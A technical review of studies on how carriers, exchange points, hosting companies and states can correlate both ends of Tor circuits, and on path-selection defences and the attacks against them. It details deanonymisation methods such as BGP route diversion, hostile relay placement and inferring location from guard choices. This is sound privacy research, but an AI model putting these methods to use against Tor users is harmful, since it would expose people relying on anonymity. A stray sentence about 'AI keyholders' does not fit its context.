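Two further models kept the web user's schedule but changed the port, using one that most exits accept in the first model and one that few accept in the second. The choice of port matters against hostile relays, which get more of the traffic when few honest exits accept it, but makes little difference against adversaries that control networks.

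The researchers simulated each schedule 50,000 times over the first three months of 2013. They placed the users in five provider networks, four German and one Italian, that Edman and Syverson had found to be common among Tor users. For each location and schedule, they chose as the adversary the AS that could see both ends of the most connections, excluding the user's own provider and the networks that hosted the sites.

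| User | Least safe location: exposed within one day | Least safe location: exposed within three months | Safest location: exposed within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical web | 45.9% | over 98% | 44% |
| Chat | 64.9% | over 98% | over 50% (half by day 44) |
| BitTorrent | 76.4% | over 98% | 38% |

Even in the least safe location, the adversary could see both ends of only a small share of connections. The median was 1.6% for web users, 5.1% for chat users and 0.6% for BitTorrent users. But people make thousands of connections, and one exposed connection may be enough to identify them.

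Most of the exposure came early. The route between a user and a guard seldom changes, so an adversary on that route only has to wait until it also carries traffic from one of the user's exits, which often happens within a day. An adversary on none of the routes to a user's guards has to wait for the user to change guards. In 2013 users began changing guards after 30 days, and few more users became exposed before then.

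Among users in the safest location, the chat user did worst despite making the fewest connections. The chat user had only one destination, so an adversary close to that server is on the exit side nearly every time. Visiting more sites therefore gave some protection against a network near the server, although more activity also gives a user more chances to pick a hostile relay.

Johnson and colleagues then gave the adversary a second AS. In the safest location, the median time to first compromise for a typical web user fell from over three months to one day. The drop is so steep partly because the median is the time by which half of users have been compromised. With one AS, the share of users compromised rose quickly but levelled off below 50% for the full three months, whereas with two it passed 50% on the first day. The number of web users compromised within 30 days is a steadier measure,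 and it rose by 122%.

Even that is more than double, because either of two networks that share information can watch the user's side and either can watch the exit's side, which gives four combinations instead of one. The effect also appeared with exchange points. In the safest location, the strongest single exchange could expose 3.7% of typical web users within 30 days, but an organisation running several exchanges could expose 12.4%.

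For comparison, the well-funded relay operator in the same study had 100 mebibytes per second of bandwidth, about as much as some volunteer groups contributed at the time. Against this operator, every kind of user had more than an 80% chance of exposure within six months, and the median user was exposed in less than 70 days. In the least safe locations, a well-placed carrier could outperform this operator without running any relays.

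### Treating a country as one observer

A government might be able to demand records from every network in its territory. In *Measuring and mitigating AS-level adversaries against Tor*, Nithyanand, Starov and colleagues (2015) estimated how this would affect users in ten countries: Brazil, China, England, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. They ran a real Tor client through a server in each country and loaded 200 websites, half popular locally and half sensitive enough that a censor might block them. They recorded the client's circuits and predicted the routes on both sides of each circuit.

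They also considered traffic in the reverse direction, because Internet routes often differ by direction and a network may carry only the replies. Observing the replies can be enough, because a computer receiving data keeps sending back acknowledgements of how much has arrived, which reveal the timing and volume of the traffic. A network could therefore expose a circuit by observing traffic in either direction on the user's side and in either direction on the website's side.

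Nithyanand and colleagues found that a single AS could see both ends of up to 40% of circuits. This is more than double Edman and Syverson's figure of 17.81%, but differences in method may explain much of the gap. Nithyanand and colleagues dropped Edman and Syverson's requirement that an AS see traffic in the same direction on both sides. They also predicted a set of plausible routes for each side instead of one, and counted a circuit as exposed if any route on one side shared an AS with any route on the other.

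They checked how much this overcounts. In 25% of the circuits they had counted as exposed, every combination of routes shared an AS, and in 56% at least half did. If all combinations were equally likely, the share of circuits actually exposed would be between 16% and 31%, much closer to the earlier estimate.

Next they let ASes with the same owner work together, which raised the share of exposed circuits only from 40% to 42%. The 40% already included every circuit that a single AS could see at both ends, so common ownership added only those where one of a company's ASes was on the user's side and another was on the website's side. Common ownership made more difference in Brazil and Germany, where large telecoms groups own several ASes, raising the share of vulnerable websites by 8 to 10%.

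Against a state, the figure jumped to 85%. Nithyanand and colleagues defined a state-level adversary as one that can see the traffic of every AS operating in the user's own country. Let U be the set of ASes on the user's side of a circuit, W the set on the website's side, and S the set of ASes in the user's country. The two tests are then:

- A single AS exposes the circuit if U and W have a member in common.
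- The state exposes the circuit if U and S have a member in common, and W and S do too.

Suppose a user in Germany connects through one German provider and visits a website hosted by a rival German company, and the two routes share no AS. Under this definition the German state can see both ends, although no single AS can.

A state can almost always observe the user's side of a connection made from within its borders, because the user's provider nearly always operates in the same country. The state can then see both ends if traffic between the exit and the website touches that country at any point. This happens often, since locally popular sites tend to be hosted locally and half of the sites in the test were locally popular. For the American list, 95% of the sites triggered requests to networks in the United States. The corresponding shares were 57% for Russia and 47% for China.

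The 85% therefore depends heavily on which sites people visit, and a user who visited only foreign sites might do better. It is also based on the assumption that a government has access to every network in its territory, which will be too pessimistic for some countries. But it leaves out foreign governments, including those of the countries where the guard, the exit and the carriers are.

China and Iran stood out even when the adversary was a single AS rather than a state. For up to 8% of requests from those countries, one AS could see both ends of more than 95% of the circuits Tor could have built, so choosing different relays would hardly help. When the adversary was a state, more than 95% of requests for a site's main page from Brazil, China, France, Iran and the United States were vulnerable.

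The researchers also varied the number of guards. With one guard, more than 15% of the pairs of user and website networks had no safe circuit. A second guard reduced the problem, and a third made little further difference. Tor has since moved most traffic to a single guard, so a user with an unlucky route keeps it for longer.

### Simulations from 2026

Newer simulations suggest that the large carriers are still the main problem. The Tor Project removes relays that run outdated software, and in *Sociotechnical Aspects of Tor Relay Rejection*, Dejaeghere, Goffaux and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing them harmed users. They updated TorPS and simulated 10,000 users visiting the 100 most popular websites around the time of each of four removals between December 2021 and May 2023. They ran each simulation twice, once with the outdated relays removed and once with them left in place. The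 adversaries were the two ASes that most often appeared at both ends, each acting separately.

The removals did little harm. The first exposed about another 1% of users, because people who lost their guards had to pick new ones, and the last exposed about another 0.3%. Normal relay turnover would have exposed as many people as the first removal within four days. But the share of exposed users was already high before any removal, which Dejaeghere and colleagues attribute to the Internet's reliance on large carriers such as Hurricane Electric and Level 3. They add that counting every AS able to see both ends, not just the top two, would bring a user's chance of exposure closer to 100%.

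In 2004, Feamster and Dingledine found the carrier Level 3 on 29% of the routes between Tor relays in different ASes. In 2013, Johnson and colleagues listed Level 3 and Hurricane Electric among the strongest adversaries for BitTorrent users at Deutsche Telekom. Tor now has almost 300 times as many relays as it did in early 2004, but their traffic still passes through some of the same carriers.

Dejaeghere and colleagues also simulated 20 hostile guards and 10 hostile exits, each about as fast as the network's best relays. They concluded that the concentration of routes in a few ASes matters more than the concentration of traffic in a few relays. Their results for exchange points are less certain, because two ASes may meet at several exchanges or have a private link that avoids them all. Simulating every possible exchange gave slightly higher exposure than choosing one at random.

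*On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services* (2026) uses simulation to estimate how many onion services an Internet provider could observe through the traffic between them and their guards. An average tier-1 provider could see traffic in at least one direction for 73,774 of 77,787 services, or 95%. This figure covers only one side of the connection, so it isn't comparable with the 40% or 85% above. The estimate also depends on where the services are, which nobody knows well because they hide their locations. Still, a provider that can observe one side for so many services needs only some way of observing the other.

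### From seeing traffic to identifying someone

All of these estimates except the 2007 traceroutes rely on predicted routes, which can differ significantly from measured ones, as Nithyanand and colleagues acknowledge, citing *Defending Tor from Network Adversaries* (2014). A wrong prediction can show a shared network that doesn't exist or miss a real one, so we can't assume that the estimates are all too high or all too low.

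The simulations show which companies could record both ends of a circuit, not which ones do. Recording may be awkward even for a willing carrier, because its network can span continents and traffic may go out through one set of routers and come back through another. Johnson and colleagues point out that an exchange usually occupies a single location, so one rogue employee there might manage what would take a coordinated effort at a large carrier. An exchange could therefore be the more practical place to attack, even if it appears on fewer circuits than a carrier does.

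Finally, the adversary has to match the traffic at the two ends. Johnson and colleagues assumed that matching always works. Hong and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. They used TorPS with recent relay data to model hostile relays, ASes and exchanges. A network in their simulation could collect so many flows that an earlier matching method ran out of memory comparing them all.

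## Measurements of the live network: routes taken and where relays sit

In January 2014, the operators of 28 Tor relays in 14 countries ran traceroute from their relays for *Defending Tor from Network Adversaries*, which checked predicted routes against real ones. The relays had 23% of Tor's guard capacity and 26% of its exit capacity. The goal was to trace the route from each relay to one random address in each of the roughly 500,000 address blocks that networks were announcing to one another. The operators collected 17.2 million traceroutes in a week.

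### Predicted and measured routes

Many routers ignore traceroute, so 94% of the results had gaps. Juen and colleagues filled some of them with stretches that the same relay had recorded on other routes, and got complete lists of ASes for about 5.3 million routes. When they predicted the same routes with Qiu and Gao's method, the prediction matched the measured ASes only about 20% of the time. With five guesses per route, at least one was right 48% of the time. Qiu and Gao had reported 60% for one guess and 83% for five, but they had checked their predictions against BGP tables, the same kind of data the method uses as input.

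Some of this disagreement may come from traceroute. In 128 cases a relay traced two routes to the same small block of addresses within two hours, and only 20% of these pairs were identical. The sample is small, and the two traces in a pair could go to different addresses in the block. In a much larger public collection, routes to the same announced block crossed the same ASes 81% of the time. So measured routes are probably the better guide, but not all of the 80% mismatch comes from errors in the predictions.

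To see how the errors affected Tor, Juen and colleagues used TorPS to simulate a week of connections by the typical web user from Johnson and colleagues' simulations. For 141 million simulated connections, they had both a predicted and a measured route on each side. On the measured routes, a single AS could see both ends of 10.9% of connections. The predicted routes gave almost the same total, about 11%, but the two methods identified the same AS for only 2.6% of connections. The totals were close because the predictions missed an observer on 8.4% of connections and wrongly included one on 8.5%.

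The predicted total was therefore about right, but the predicted list of networks was mostly wrong. Hurricane Electric ranked first among the predicted observers, yet it was never at both ends of a connection in the measured routes. Level 3 appeared much less often than predicted. The Swedish carrier Telia could see both ends of 0.5% of connections in both the predicted and the measured routes.

For exchange points even the total was wrong. The predictions had an exchange at both ends of about 40% of connections, against less than 1% on the measured routes. Two large ASes may meet at many exchanges, and the prediction counted every exchange where anyone had seen them meet. On average that gave three to eight possible exchanges per route, while most measured routes crossed none. (Traceroute can miss an exchange whose addresses are not on public lists, so the true share may be somewhat higher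 than 1%.)

Users are still not safe: with 10.9% of connections exposed to some AS, a user who makes thousands of connections is almost certain to have at least one exposed within a week.

### Routes that differ by direction, change or get diverted

Measuring routes once, in one direction, still understates what an AS can see. In *RAPTOR*, Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2015) examined three reasons for this and tested them with their own machines to avoid putting real users at risk.

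An AS may carry only the acknowledgements on one side of a circuit and only the data on the other. To test whether this is enough to link a client to its server, Sun and colleagues installed Tor on 50 computers around the world and had each download a large file from one of 50 others. They recorded five minutes of traffic at both ends and paired each client with the server whose traffic fitted best. On average, they matched 95% of the clients correctly, and it made little difference which direction of traffic they used at either end. The remaining clients matched no server.

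This test was easy because there were only 50 candidates, each sending a long, steady stream of data. It shows that acknowledgements carry enough information to identify a known suspect, but it doesn't show that an AS could sort through everybody's traffic this way.

Routes also change as links fail and networks sign new contracts. A client that keeps its guard for months will still reach it by different routes, and each new route may add an observer. Sun and colleagues measured this effect with RIPE Atlas, a worldwide set of small devices from which researchers can run traceroutes. They chose ten ASes with many Tor users, ten with many of the sites those users visit, 25 that together held about half of the guard bandwidth, and 25 that together held about half of the exit bandwidth. This gave 62,500 combinations of user, guard, exit and site AS. On the first day, at least one AS could see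 both ends of 12.8% of the combinations if only traffic from the user to the site was counted. Counting traffic in either direction raised the share to 21.3%. Over three weeks of daily measurements, 31.8% of the combinations were exposed at least once.

These percentages weight every combination equally, although a client would pick some far more often than others. Their growth is more informative than their level because it comes from comparing the same combinations over time.

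The third reason is that an AS can put itself on a route. BGP was designed assuming that networks announce only addresses they can reach. An AS that announces somebody else's addresses may receive traffic meant for them, and if it forwards that traffic to the rightful owner, the connection stays up and the user notices nothing. Sun and colleagues diverted traffic to a guard of their own, at addresses they were entitled to announce. All 50 of their clients stayed connected, and the diverted traffic let the researchers match 90% of the clients to the right server. They missed 8% and got 2% wrong, which they attributed to the clients sharing one guard and therefore having similar speeds.

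Route diversions with no obvious connection to Tor have also affected its relays. In April 2014 the Indonesian carrier Indosat, which normally announced about 300 address blocks, announced 417,038. These included the addresses of 44 Tor relays, 38 of them guards. Sun and colleagues make no claim about Indosat's intentions, but they were surprised that neither Tor's developers nor researchers had noticed that relays were affected. They propose monitoring BGP announcements for signs of such diversions, among other defences.

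### RIPE Atlas and the hosts of websites

*An Extended View on Measuring Tor AS-level Adversaries* (Gegenhuber, Maier and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest set of measurements. By then RIPE Atlas had more than 11,000 devices in over 3,600 ASes. The study covered users in Germany and the United States in 2020 and again in September 2022, when it added Russia and IPv6, the newer addressing system.

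For each country, the researchers picked about ten ASes to stand for users, and they used the ASes of popular websites as destinations. They traced routes from users to guards and back, and from exits to websites and back. For each AS on a route, they added up the chances that a client would choose the relays behind it. The measuring devices were in ASes whose relays account for about 80% of guard selections but only 43% of exit selections, so more than half of the routes starting at exits went unmeasured. The routes from websites covered all the exits.

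In the researchers' worked example, a user at their institute in Vienna visits a copy of the Tor Project's website at Hetzner, a German hosting company. Hetzner could see both ends of 22.4% of that user's possible circuits in 2022, up from 19.9% in 2020. No other AS could see both ends of even 1%. Hetzner hosted both the site and guards that received 22.4% of all guard selections, so it did not need to carry anyone else's traffic. Tor's address check cannot prevent this because the client compares relays' addresses only with one another, not with the website's address.

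The check also does not stop relays hosted at Hetzner from taking neighbouring positions in a circuit. The operator of one guard there found that 15% of the guard's traffic went on to another relay in the same AS.

Over IPv6, Hetzner's share in the example was higher, at 35%, because fewer guards support IPv6 and Hetzner hosts many of those that do. In the Vienna example, Hurricane Electric was on the routes to guards that account for 8.7% of selections and on the routes from exits that account for 39.3%, which puts it at both ends of about 3.4% of circuits. For American users, it was on IPv6 routes more often than on IPv4 routes. Hurricane Electric did not appear at both ends of any circuit in the 2014 traceroutes, but it did eight years later, mainly over IPv6, which the earlier study had not measured.

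For Russia, Gegenhuber and colleagues looked at websites that the government blocks and that are hosted in Russia or Ukraine. They found that Russian users were less exposed than German or American users to carriers that could see both ends of a circuit, and that the main carriers able to do so were Western companies. The exception was the Russian network RASCOM, which was the provider for one group of users in the test and also carried traffic to one of the blocked sites from exits that account for 52.3% of selections. A RASCOM customer visiting that site would therefore have had RASCOM at both ends of about half of all possible circuits. RASCOM could not see both ends for customers of the other Russian providers.

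The measurements are too limited to support the researchers' conclusion that a government in the region could not match the two ends of its citizens' traffic. The researchers counted one AS at a time, so they did not account for a state that can demand records from several. Coverage was also low in Russia, where the ASes with RIPE Atlas devices served only 26% of Internet users in 2022, compared with 92% in Germany and 86% in the United States.

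### Where the relays are in 2026

Hetzner's position comes from the number of relays it hosts, and relays have become more concentrated over the past decade. *Towards an Autonomous System Monitor for Mitigating Correlation Attacks* (Hoang, 2016), the usual point of comparison, found that the ten ASes with the most relays held over 30% of Tor's bandwidth. Several of these had little bandwidth. Deutsche Telekom, for example, had 194 relays with 0.24% of the total. The ten ASes with the most bandwidth held 49.0%, which is a fairer comparison with 1AEO's figure for December 2026. Both figures use the weights that the directory authorities publish for each relay, which determine how often clients choose it.

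| | March 2015 (Hoang) | December 2026 (1AEO) |
|---|---|---|
| Relays | 6,697 | 10,322 |
| ASes with relays | 1,220 | 1,022 |
| Share of OVH | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Share of Hetzner | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Share of the three largest ASes | 29.9% | 33.6% |
| Share of the ten largest ASes | 49.0% | 61.4% |

Tor gained over 3,600 relays in this period but lost about 200 ASes. OVH, a French hosting company, was the largest host in both years. Church of Cyberology, a newer network, is now second, with 11.4% of the weight. Ranking networks by number of relays would again give a different order, since 1AEO's own network has 1,215 relays, or 11.8% of the total, but is not among the three largest by weight.

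Relays are also concentrated in a few countries. Germany has 31.5% of the weight, the Netherlands 19.5% and the United States 14.8%, so three governments have jurisdiction over almost two thirds of it. The European Union has 75.8%. The Fourteen Eyes, a group of countries whose intelligence agencies share information, have 83.6%.

Tor's weight is less concentrated among operators than among hosts. *Meet the Heroes Powering Tor's Anonymity Network*, a ranking page from nothingtohide.nl, groups relays by the contact details that operators publish. The ten largest operators had about 33% of the weight, roughly half as much as the ten largest ASes. The page is undated and lists only 753 relays for 1AEO, so its shares will not match December's exactly. An adversary who can compel hosting companies would therefore reach more of Tor with ten orders than one who has to target ten operators.

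Exits are an exception. The largest exit operator, quetzalcoatl-relays.org, had 13.9% of exit weight, and the top three had 30.5%. The largest ran no guards, so its declared relays could not hold both ends of a circuit. Another operator, prsv.ch, had 185 guards and 158 exits, spread over 15 countries and 17 ASes. Its relays look diverse by location, but only the family check reliably stops a client from using one as guard and another as exit.

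An AS can look just as diverse. Hoang describes one with three relays, two in Sweden and one in Liberia according to address records. The Liberian relay was in a different /16 from the Swedish ones, so a client could have used it as the exit and a Swedish relay as the guard. A rule requiring relays in different countries would also have allowed this circuit, even though the same AS would have been at both ends. Together, the three relays had almost 2% of Tor's bandwidth in 2015.

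### Differences in method and changes in the network

The simulations and the measurements agree best on how often some AS can see both ends, provided that they count in the same way.

| Study | Routes | Traffic in one direction | Traffic in either direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juen and colleagues, 2014 data | Predicted, one per side | 12.1% | 21.6% |
| Juen and colleagues, 2014 data | Measured | 10.9% | not measured |
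| Sun and colleagues, first day | Measured | 12.8% | 21.3% |

The results match more closely than one would expect, since the two studies chose different users and websites. Still, the match suggests that about a fifth is a reasonable estimate for that period, and that the 40% found by Nithyanand and colleagues is too high. The corrected range for that figure, 16% to 31%, fits the measurements well. Like Nithyanand and colleagues, Juen and colleagues tried several predicted routes per side, and the exposed share rose from 12.1% with one to 62.0% with five.

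This table excludes Gegenhuber and colleagues' results because they estimated the chance that one named AS could expose a circuit, usually for the website where that AS was best placed, rather than the share of circuits that any AS could expose. The figure for each AS can be low even when the total for all of them is high.

The disagreement over internet exchanges also comes mostly from differences in method, because the predictions listed exchanges that the traffic could have crossed but usually didn't. Murdoch and Zieliński's figure of 27% for the London exchange doesn't contradict this, because it is for single routes, not both ends of a circuit.

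It is harder to tell how the importance of individual carriers has changed. Wang and Cho followed the BGP routes to Tor's relays from 2015 to 2025. Level 3 was on about 15% of routes to guards in 2015, weighted by bandwidth, while no carrier has exceeded 8% since 2023. Much of that decline is probably real, because it coincides with mergers and rerouting among the large carriers. Gegenhuber and colleagues also found that Level 3 appeared less often on the exit side in 2022 than in 2020, but part of that drop may be because only their 2020 sample included a destination inside Level 3's own network. Individual users' exposure can also differ from the average. In 2022, Level 3 was still on the routes from the institute in Vienna to guards that together accounted for a third of all guard selections.

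The Dutch volunteer group Hart voor Internetvrijheid went from fewer than 20 relays to over 300 between 2023 and 2024, all in one AS that reaches the Internet through SURF, the Dutch research network. Wang and Cho calculate that by 2024 SURF was on 59% of routes to exits. That probably overstates what SURF could see, because their measure also gives more weight to ASes that own many addresses, and the group never had more than about a fifth of exit bandwidth. Even so, the hundreds of honest relays that made Tor larger also let SURF see far more of its traffic.

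The traceroute studies looked for a single AS or exchange on both sides of a circuit. They therefore did not test the highest simulated figure, in which 85% of circuits are exposed to a state that can watch every AS in its territory. Gegenhuber and colleagues acknowledge that a company with several ASes, or a government that can compel the ASes in its jurisdiction, would see more than their results show.

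## Trials of path selection that avoids shared networks and providers

A Tor client could avoid some of these observers by considering Internet routes when it chooses relays. Researchers have designed several clients that do this, and later studies have found ways to attack most of them.

### Checking routes before choosing relays

A location-aware client predicts which ASes carry traffic between the user and each possible guard, and between each possible exit and the website. It discards every guard and exit pair whose two paths share an AS. Then it chooses among the remaining pairs, ideally in proportion to their bandwidth, so that slow relays don't get more traffic than they can handle.

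The client has to predict routes on the user's own computer, because a prediction service would learn both the user's address and the website. *LASTor*, by Akhoondi, Yu and Madhyastha, estimates that downloading exact routes for every combination would take about 500 MB, and the routes would soon be out of date. Their 2012 client, also called LASTor, instead predicts a set of ASes that the traffic might cross. It uses a map of links between ASes, the approximate length of each route, and a list of triples. A triple (A, B, C) means that a known route runs from A through B to C, so B evidently carries traffic between A and C. If a route is four ASes long, LASTor collects the ASes on every chain of that length in which every three consecutive ASes form a known triple. The initial data take up 13 MB, and updates take about 1.5 MB a week.

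Akhoondi and colleagues tested this on measured routes, using ordinary Internet routers in place of Tor relays. For the median combination of user and website, Tor's address-block check missed 57% of the guard–exit pairs that shared an AS, while LASTor missed 11%. However, LASTor also discarded about 45% of all possible paths, many of them harmless.

LASTor also prefers relays close to the direct line between user and website, which cut the median delay by 25%. But the researchers measured this with tiny requests that fetch no page content, and LASTor ignores bandwidth when it picks relays. When another group loaded whole pages, LASTor's throughput was 70% lower than ordinary Tor's (Nithyanand, Singh and colleagues, 2016, *Holding all the ASes*).

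### Astoria, and why it helps less against a state

Nithyanand and colleagues built a client called Astoria alongside their 2015 simulations. Unlike LASTor, it accounts for traffic in each direction separately, and it can treat all the ASes of one company or country as a single observer. If several guard-exit pairs are safe, it picks one with probability proportional to the guard's bandwidth times the exit's.

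If no pair is safe, Astoria tries to keep any one observer from seeing too many circuits. It gives each pair of guard i and exit j a probability P(i, j), and sets these probabilities to minimise z, where

z = the largest value, over all observers A, of the sum of P(i, j) for the pairs that A can observe

Suppose that one AS can observe circuits through guards 1 and 2, and another can observe circuits through guard 3. A client that chose evenly among the three guards would expose two thirds of its circuits to the first AS. If it instead used guards 1 and 2 a quarter of the time each and guard 3 half the time, each AS could observe half of its circuits.

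The researchers loaded the same 200 websites per country with Astoria as with ordinary Tor.

| Adversary | Exposed circuits: ordinary Tor | Exposed circuits: Astoria | Websites with any exposed request: ordinary Tor | Websites with any exposed request: Astoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AS | 40% | 2% | 53% | 8% |
| ASes with the same owner | 42% | 5% | 56% | 13% |
| The user's own state | 85% | 25% | 88% | 34% |

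The median page took 8.3 seconds to load with Astoria, up from 5.9 with ordinary Tor. Ordinary Tor builds circuits in advance, but Astoria must wait for the destination before choosing an exit, and then it needs time to predict the routes.

Astoria's real gain is probably smaller than the one in the table. The researchers judged its circuits with the same kind of route prediction that Astoria had used to choose them, so the results would also omit any AS that the predictions missed. Astoria also had three guards to choose from, whereas Tor now sends most traffic through one. A client that keeps a single guard can avoid a shared AS only by changing the exit.

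The figure for states stays high because a state can observe both sides whenever the user and the website are in its country, whichever relays the client picks. Astoria can only help with foreign websites, by finding an exit whose traffic reaches the site without crossing the user's country. Exposure fell steeply everywhere except in the United States, where most of the test sites used American networks, and many of the other routes used American carriers.

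### Resilient guards and trusted routes

Other designs don't compare the two sides of each circuit. Counter-RAPTOR, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2017, is meant to protect users from the route diversions they had demonstrated two years earlier. Suppose that another AS falsely announces a guard's addresses. The guard's resilience, r, is the probability that the user's AS would still send its traffic to the real guard. The client combines an adjusted version of this number, r′, with the guard's share of bandwidth, b:

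weight = α × r′ + (1 − α) × b

The recommended α is 0.5, which weights the two terms equally. *Guard Placement Attacks on Path Selection Algorithms for Tor* (Wan, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) reports that Counter-RAPTOR improved users' resilience by up to 36% on average and up to 166% for some users.

In DeNASA (2016), clients choose only guards they can reach without crossing Level 3 or Telia, the carriers most often able to see both ends of a connection. This rule doesn't depend on the website, so the client can apply it in advance.

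*Avoiding The Man on the Wire* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) presents TAPS (trust-aware path selection), a system that lets users decide which observers to worry about. Users' beliefs are expressed as probabilities that a given adversary is watching particular relays or routes, and the client favors circuits that those adversaries are less likely to observe. TAPS can account for an adversary who controls many networks, but its protection depends on how accurate the user's beliefs are.

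### A rule for hosting companies

A client can also compare the companies that host its relays. *Hiding Amongst the Clouds* (Jones, Arye and colleagues, 2011) proposed Cloud-based Onion Routing (COR), a paid network similar to Tor with relays on rented cloud servers. Each relay would involve two parties, the operator who runs the software and the hosting company that owns the machine. The hosting company has administrative control over the server, so it could spy on the relay without the operator's help.

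COR therefore requires the first and last relays to have different operators and different hosting companies. An operator may not run the relays on both sides of another operator's single relay, because that operator could easily match the traffic entering the relay with the traffic leaving it. Finally, a circuit must pass through at least two relays in each data centre it uses. Someone watching the data centre's outside connections then sees traffic enter at one machine and leave from another, and would need to match the two flows.

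Jones and colleagues estimated that carrying Tor's traffic at the time this way would cost about $61,200 a month at Amazon's prices. They tested the speed of a prototype, but not how well the rules protected users. One of their five test circuits started in Amazon's American data centre, passed through the hosting company Rackspace, and ended in Amazon's European data centre. That was fine for measuring speed, but in real use it would break the rule on hosting companies because Amazon would control machines at both ends.

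The rule also doesn't compare the relays' hosts with the website's host, so it wouldn't stop Hetzner from seeing both ends in the Vienna example.

### Choices that reveal the user's location

If a client's choice of relays depends on the user's location, someone who observes enough choices can infer that location. Suppose users in one AS pick a certain guard 2% of the time and users in another pick it 0.1% of the time. Seeing a client use that guard multiplies by 20 the odds that the user is in the first AS rather than the second. Seeing a second guard with the same imbalance raises the factor to 400.

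Johnson, Jansen and colleagues had already found that earlier network-aware designs were vulnerable when a user made several connections. In one attack, a hostile website loads its images and other content from servers in many ASes. A client like Astoria chooses relays separately for each destination AS, so a single page gives the attacker many clues.

Wails, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Tempest*, studied what an adversary could learn about DeNASA users over months. They assumed that the adversary could discover a user's successive guards and link them to the same person, for example because the person kept logging in to one account. They simulated users in ten ASes picked as likely to leak the most. The adversary began with 55,244 possible ASes for each user. After two guards, the remaining uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among fewer than 16 equally likely ASes, and after three,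 typically between two.

These were close to the worst cases, and the attack identifies a network rather than a person. Still, an adversary can then ask or force the network's operator to identify the user. A user who keeps each guard for about four months would reveal three guards in under a year, or sooner if a guard went offline.

TAPS defends against this problem by sorting users' ASes into clusters and having every client choose relays as if it were at its cluster's representative location. In principle, a client's choices then reveal only its cluster. But routes change, so TAPS has to redraw the clusters periodically, and an adversary who learns a user's old and new clusters can rule out every AS that isn't in both. Wails and colleagues redrew the clusters each month using data from 2016. In January, the median AS was in a cluster of 445 ASes. After one redraw, only 28 of those candidates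 remained, and with six months of clusters an adversary could identify 49% of ASes exactly. Redrawing less often would slow the leak, but clients would rely on older routes.

Counter-RAPTOR did much better, apparently because half of each guard's weight comes from its bandwidth, which is the same for every client. Even in the leakiest AS the researchers found, a hundred guard choices left the adversary with hundreds of candidates on average. At 120 days per guard, a client would take more than 30 years to make that many choices.

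*DPSelect* (Hanley, Sun and colleagues, 2019) addressed the remaining leak with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much a result reveals about the data behind it. It measured the leak by max-divergence, which depends on the largest ratio between the probabilities of choosing the same guard from two different locations. If no guard is more than twice as likely to be chosen from one location as from another, one choice can at most double an adversary's odds that the client is in one location rather than the other, and three choices can at most multiply them by eight. A tighter limit gives better protection but leaves the client less freedom to pick guards that suit its location.

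Travel causes a different problem, because a client keeps its guard when the user moves. Wails and colleagues used the travel histories of people who had shared their locations on Foursquare and Gowalla. With ordinary Tor, the median chance that a given large AS could see the connection to the guard was 2.8% for people who stayed in one country and twice that for people who had been to three. Counter-RAPTOR chooses a guard to suit the user's first location, so the guard may be a poor choice after a move. One move to another country raised the median chance of a successful diversion from 50% or 58%, depending on the data set, to about 68%. Keeping a separate guard for each region would help, but would give the user more chances to pick a hostile one.

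### Relays placed where the rule will favour them

An adversary who knows how a client chooses relays can set up relays where the client is likely to choose them. To prevent one version of this attack, in which someone rents many servers in one place, LASTor divides the globe into cells measuring two degrees of latitude by two of longitude. It picks a cell at random from the nearest 20% of cells that contain guards, and then picks a guard at random within that cell. Adding relays to a cell therefore doesn't make the cell more likely to be chosen.

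The adversary can instead put relays in cells that have few others. Wan and colleagues tried every cell that already contained a relay and found that the best location for the adversary was just north of Moscow. A guard there with 0.011% of Tor's guard bandwidth, close to the minimum allowed, would get 1.13% of guard choices, 103 times its share under ordinary Tor, when averaged over 200 cities where Tor users live.

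They also considered an adversary with 0.216% of guard bandwidth, divided among several guards where that helped.

| Selection rule | Adversary's average share of guard choices | Compared with ordinary Tor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tor | 0.216% | 1× |
| DeNASA, two guards | 0.555% | 2.6× |
| Counter-RAPTOR, 20 guards | 0.909% | 4.2× |
| LASTor | 18.22% | 84× |

Counter-RAPTOR is vulnerable because it adds resilience to bandwidth. If an adversary splits bandwidth B among K guards in the same well-connected AS, their combined weight is

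K × (α × r′ + (1 − α) × B/K) = α × K × r′ + (1 − α) × B

Splitting the bandwidth among K guards multiplies the first term by K and leaves the second unchanged, so 20 small guards attract more users than one big one.

DeNASA's results are much worse for a few users than on average. In one AS, users could reach only one honest guard without crossing Level 3 or Telia. Users in the most vulnerable AS would choose one of two well-placed hostile guards 54% of the time. For these users, avoiding the two carriers would greatly increase the chance of choosing an attacker's guard.

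Astoria can fail in a similar way. If a user has no safe pair for some website, an adversary can create one by setting up a guard and an exit in suitable ASes. Astoria would then choose the adversary's relays for every circuit to that site. Nithyanand and colleagues suggest ignoring safe pairs when there are very few of them and spreading the risk among unsafe pairs instead. But this could let some networks observe circuits that Astoria could have protected, and they did not settle how many safe pairs would be enough.

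Any published preference for unusual locations carries this risk. If a rule for choosing AI keyholders favoured countries with few candidates, an adversary would know where to put forward its own candidate, who would face little competition.

Wan and colleagues propose limiting how often clients can choose a guard, based on what it costs to run. If a guard accounts for a share c of the cost of running all Tor guards, no client may choose it with a probability above θ × c. If θ is 5, an adversary who pays 1% of the total cost can get at most 5% of choices from any location. Splitting the money among more guards doesn't help, because their combined limit stays the same. They applied this limit to Counter-RAPTOR, DeNASA and LASTor, and report that it made the attacks much weaker with little loss of the original benefits. The limit depends on an estimate of what relays cost, which they based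 on the prices of seven large hosting companies. An adversary who gets servers for less than the estimate would get more influence for the money.

### Missing routes and users without a safe pair

Clients that avoid particular ASes depend on correct route predictions. In *Holding all the ASes*, Nithyanand and colleagues compared predicted routes with 225 traceroutes from networks that host Tor exits to networks that host websites. In 40% of cases, the prediction missed at least one AS on the measured route, so a client could treat an exposed circuit as safe. In 80% of cases, the prediction included ASes that weren't on the measured route, which makes a client reject circuits it could have used.

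Their own client, Cipollino, uses measured routes from a collection called PathCache and uses predictions for the rest. In a similar test on 225 routes, PathCache included every AS for 84% of them. But it had measurements for only 23% of the routes between users and guards and 29% of those between exits and websites. Coverage was somewhat better for the fastest relays, which clients choose most often, and especially poor for users in Brazil and China. The researchers suspect that networks there block connections to Tor relays, which would also stop traceroutes from reaching the relays.

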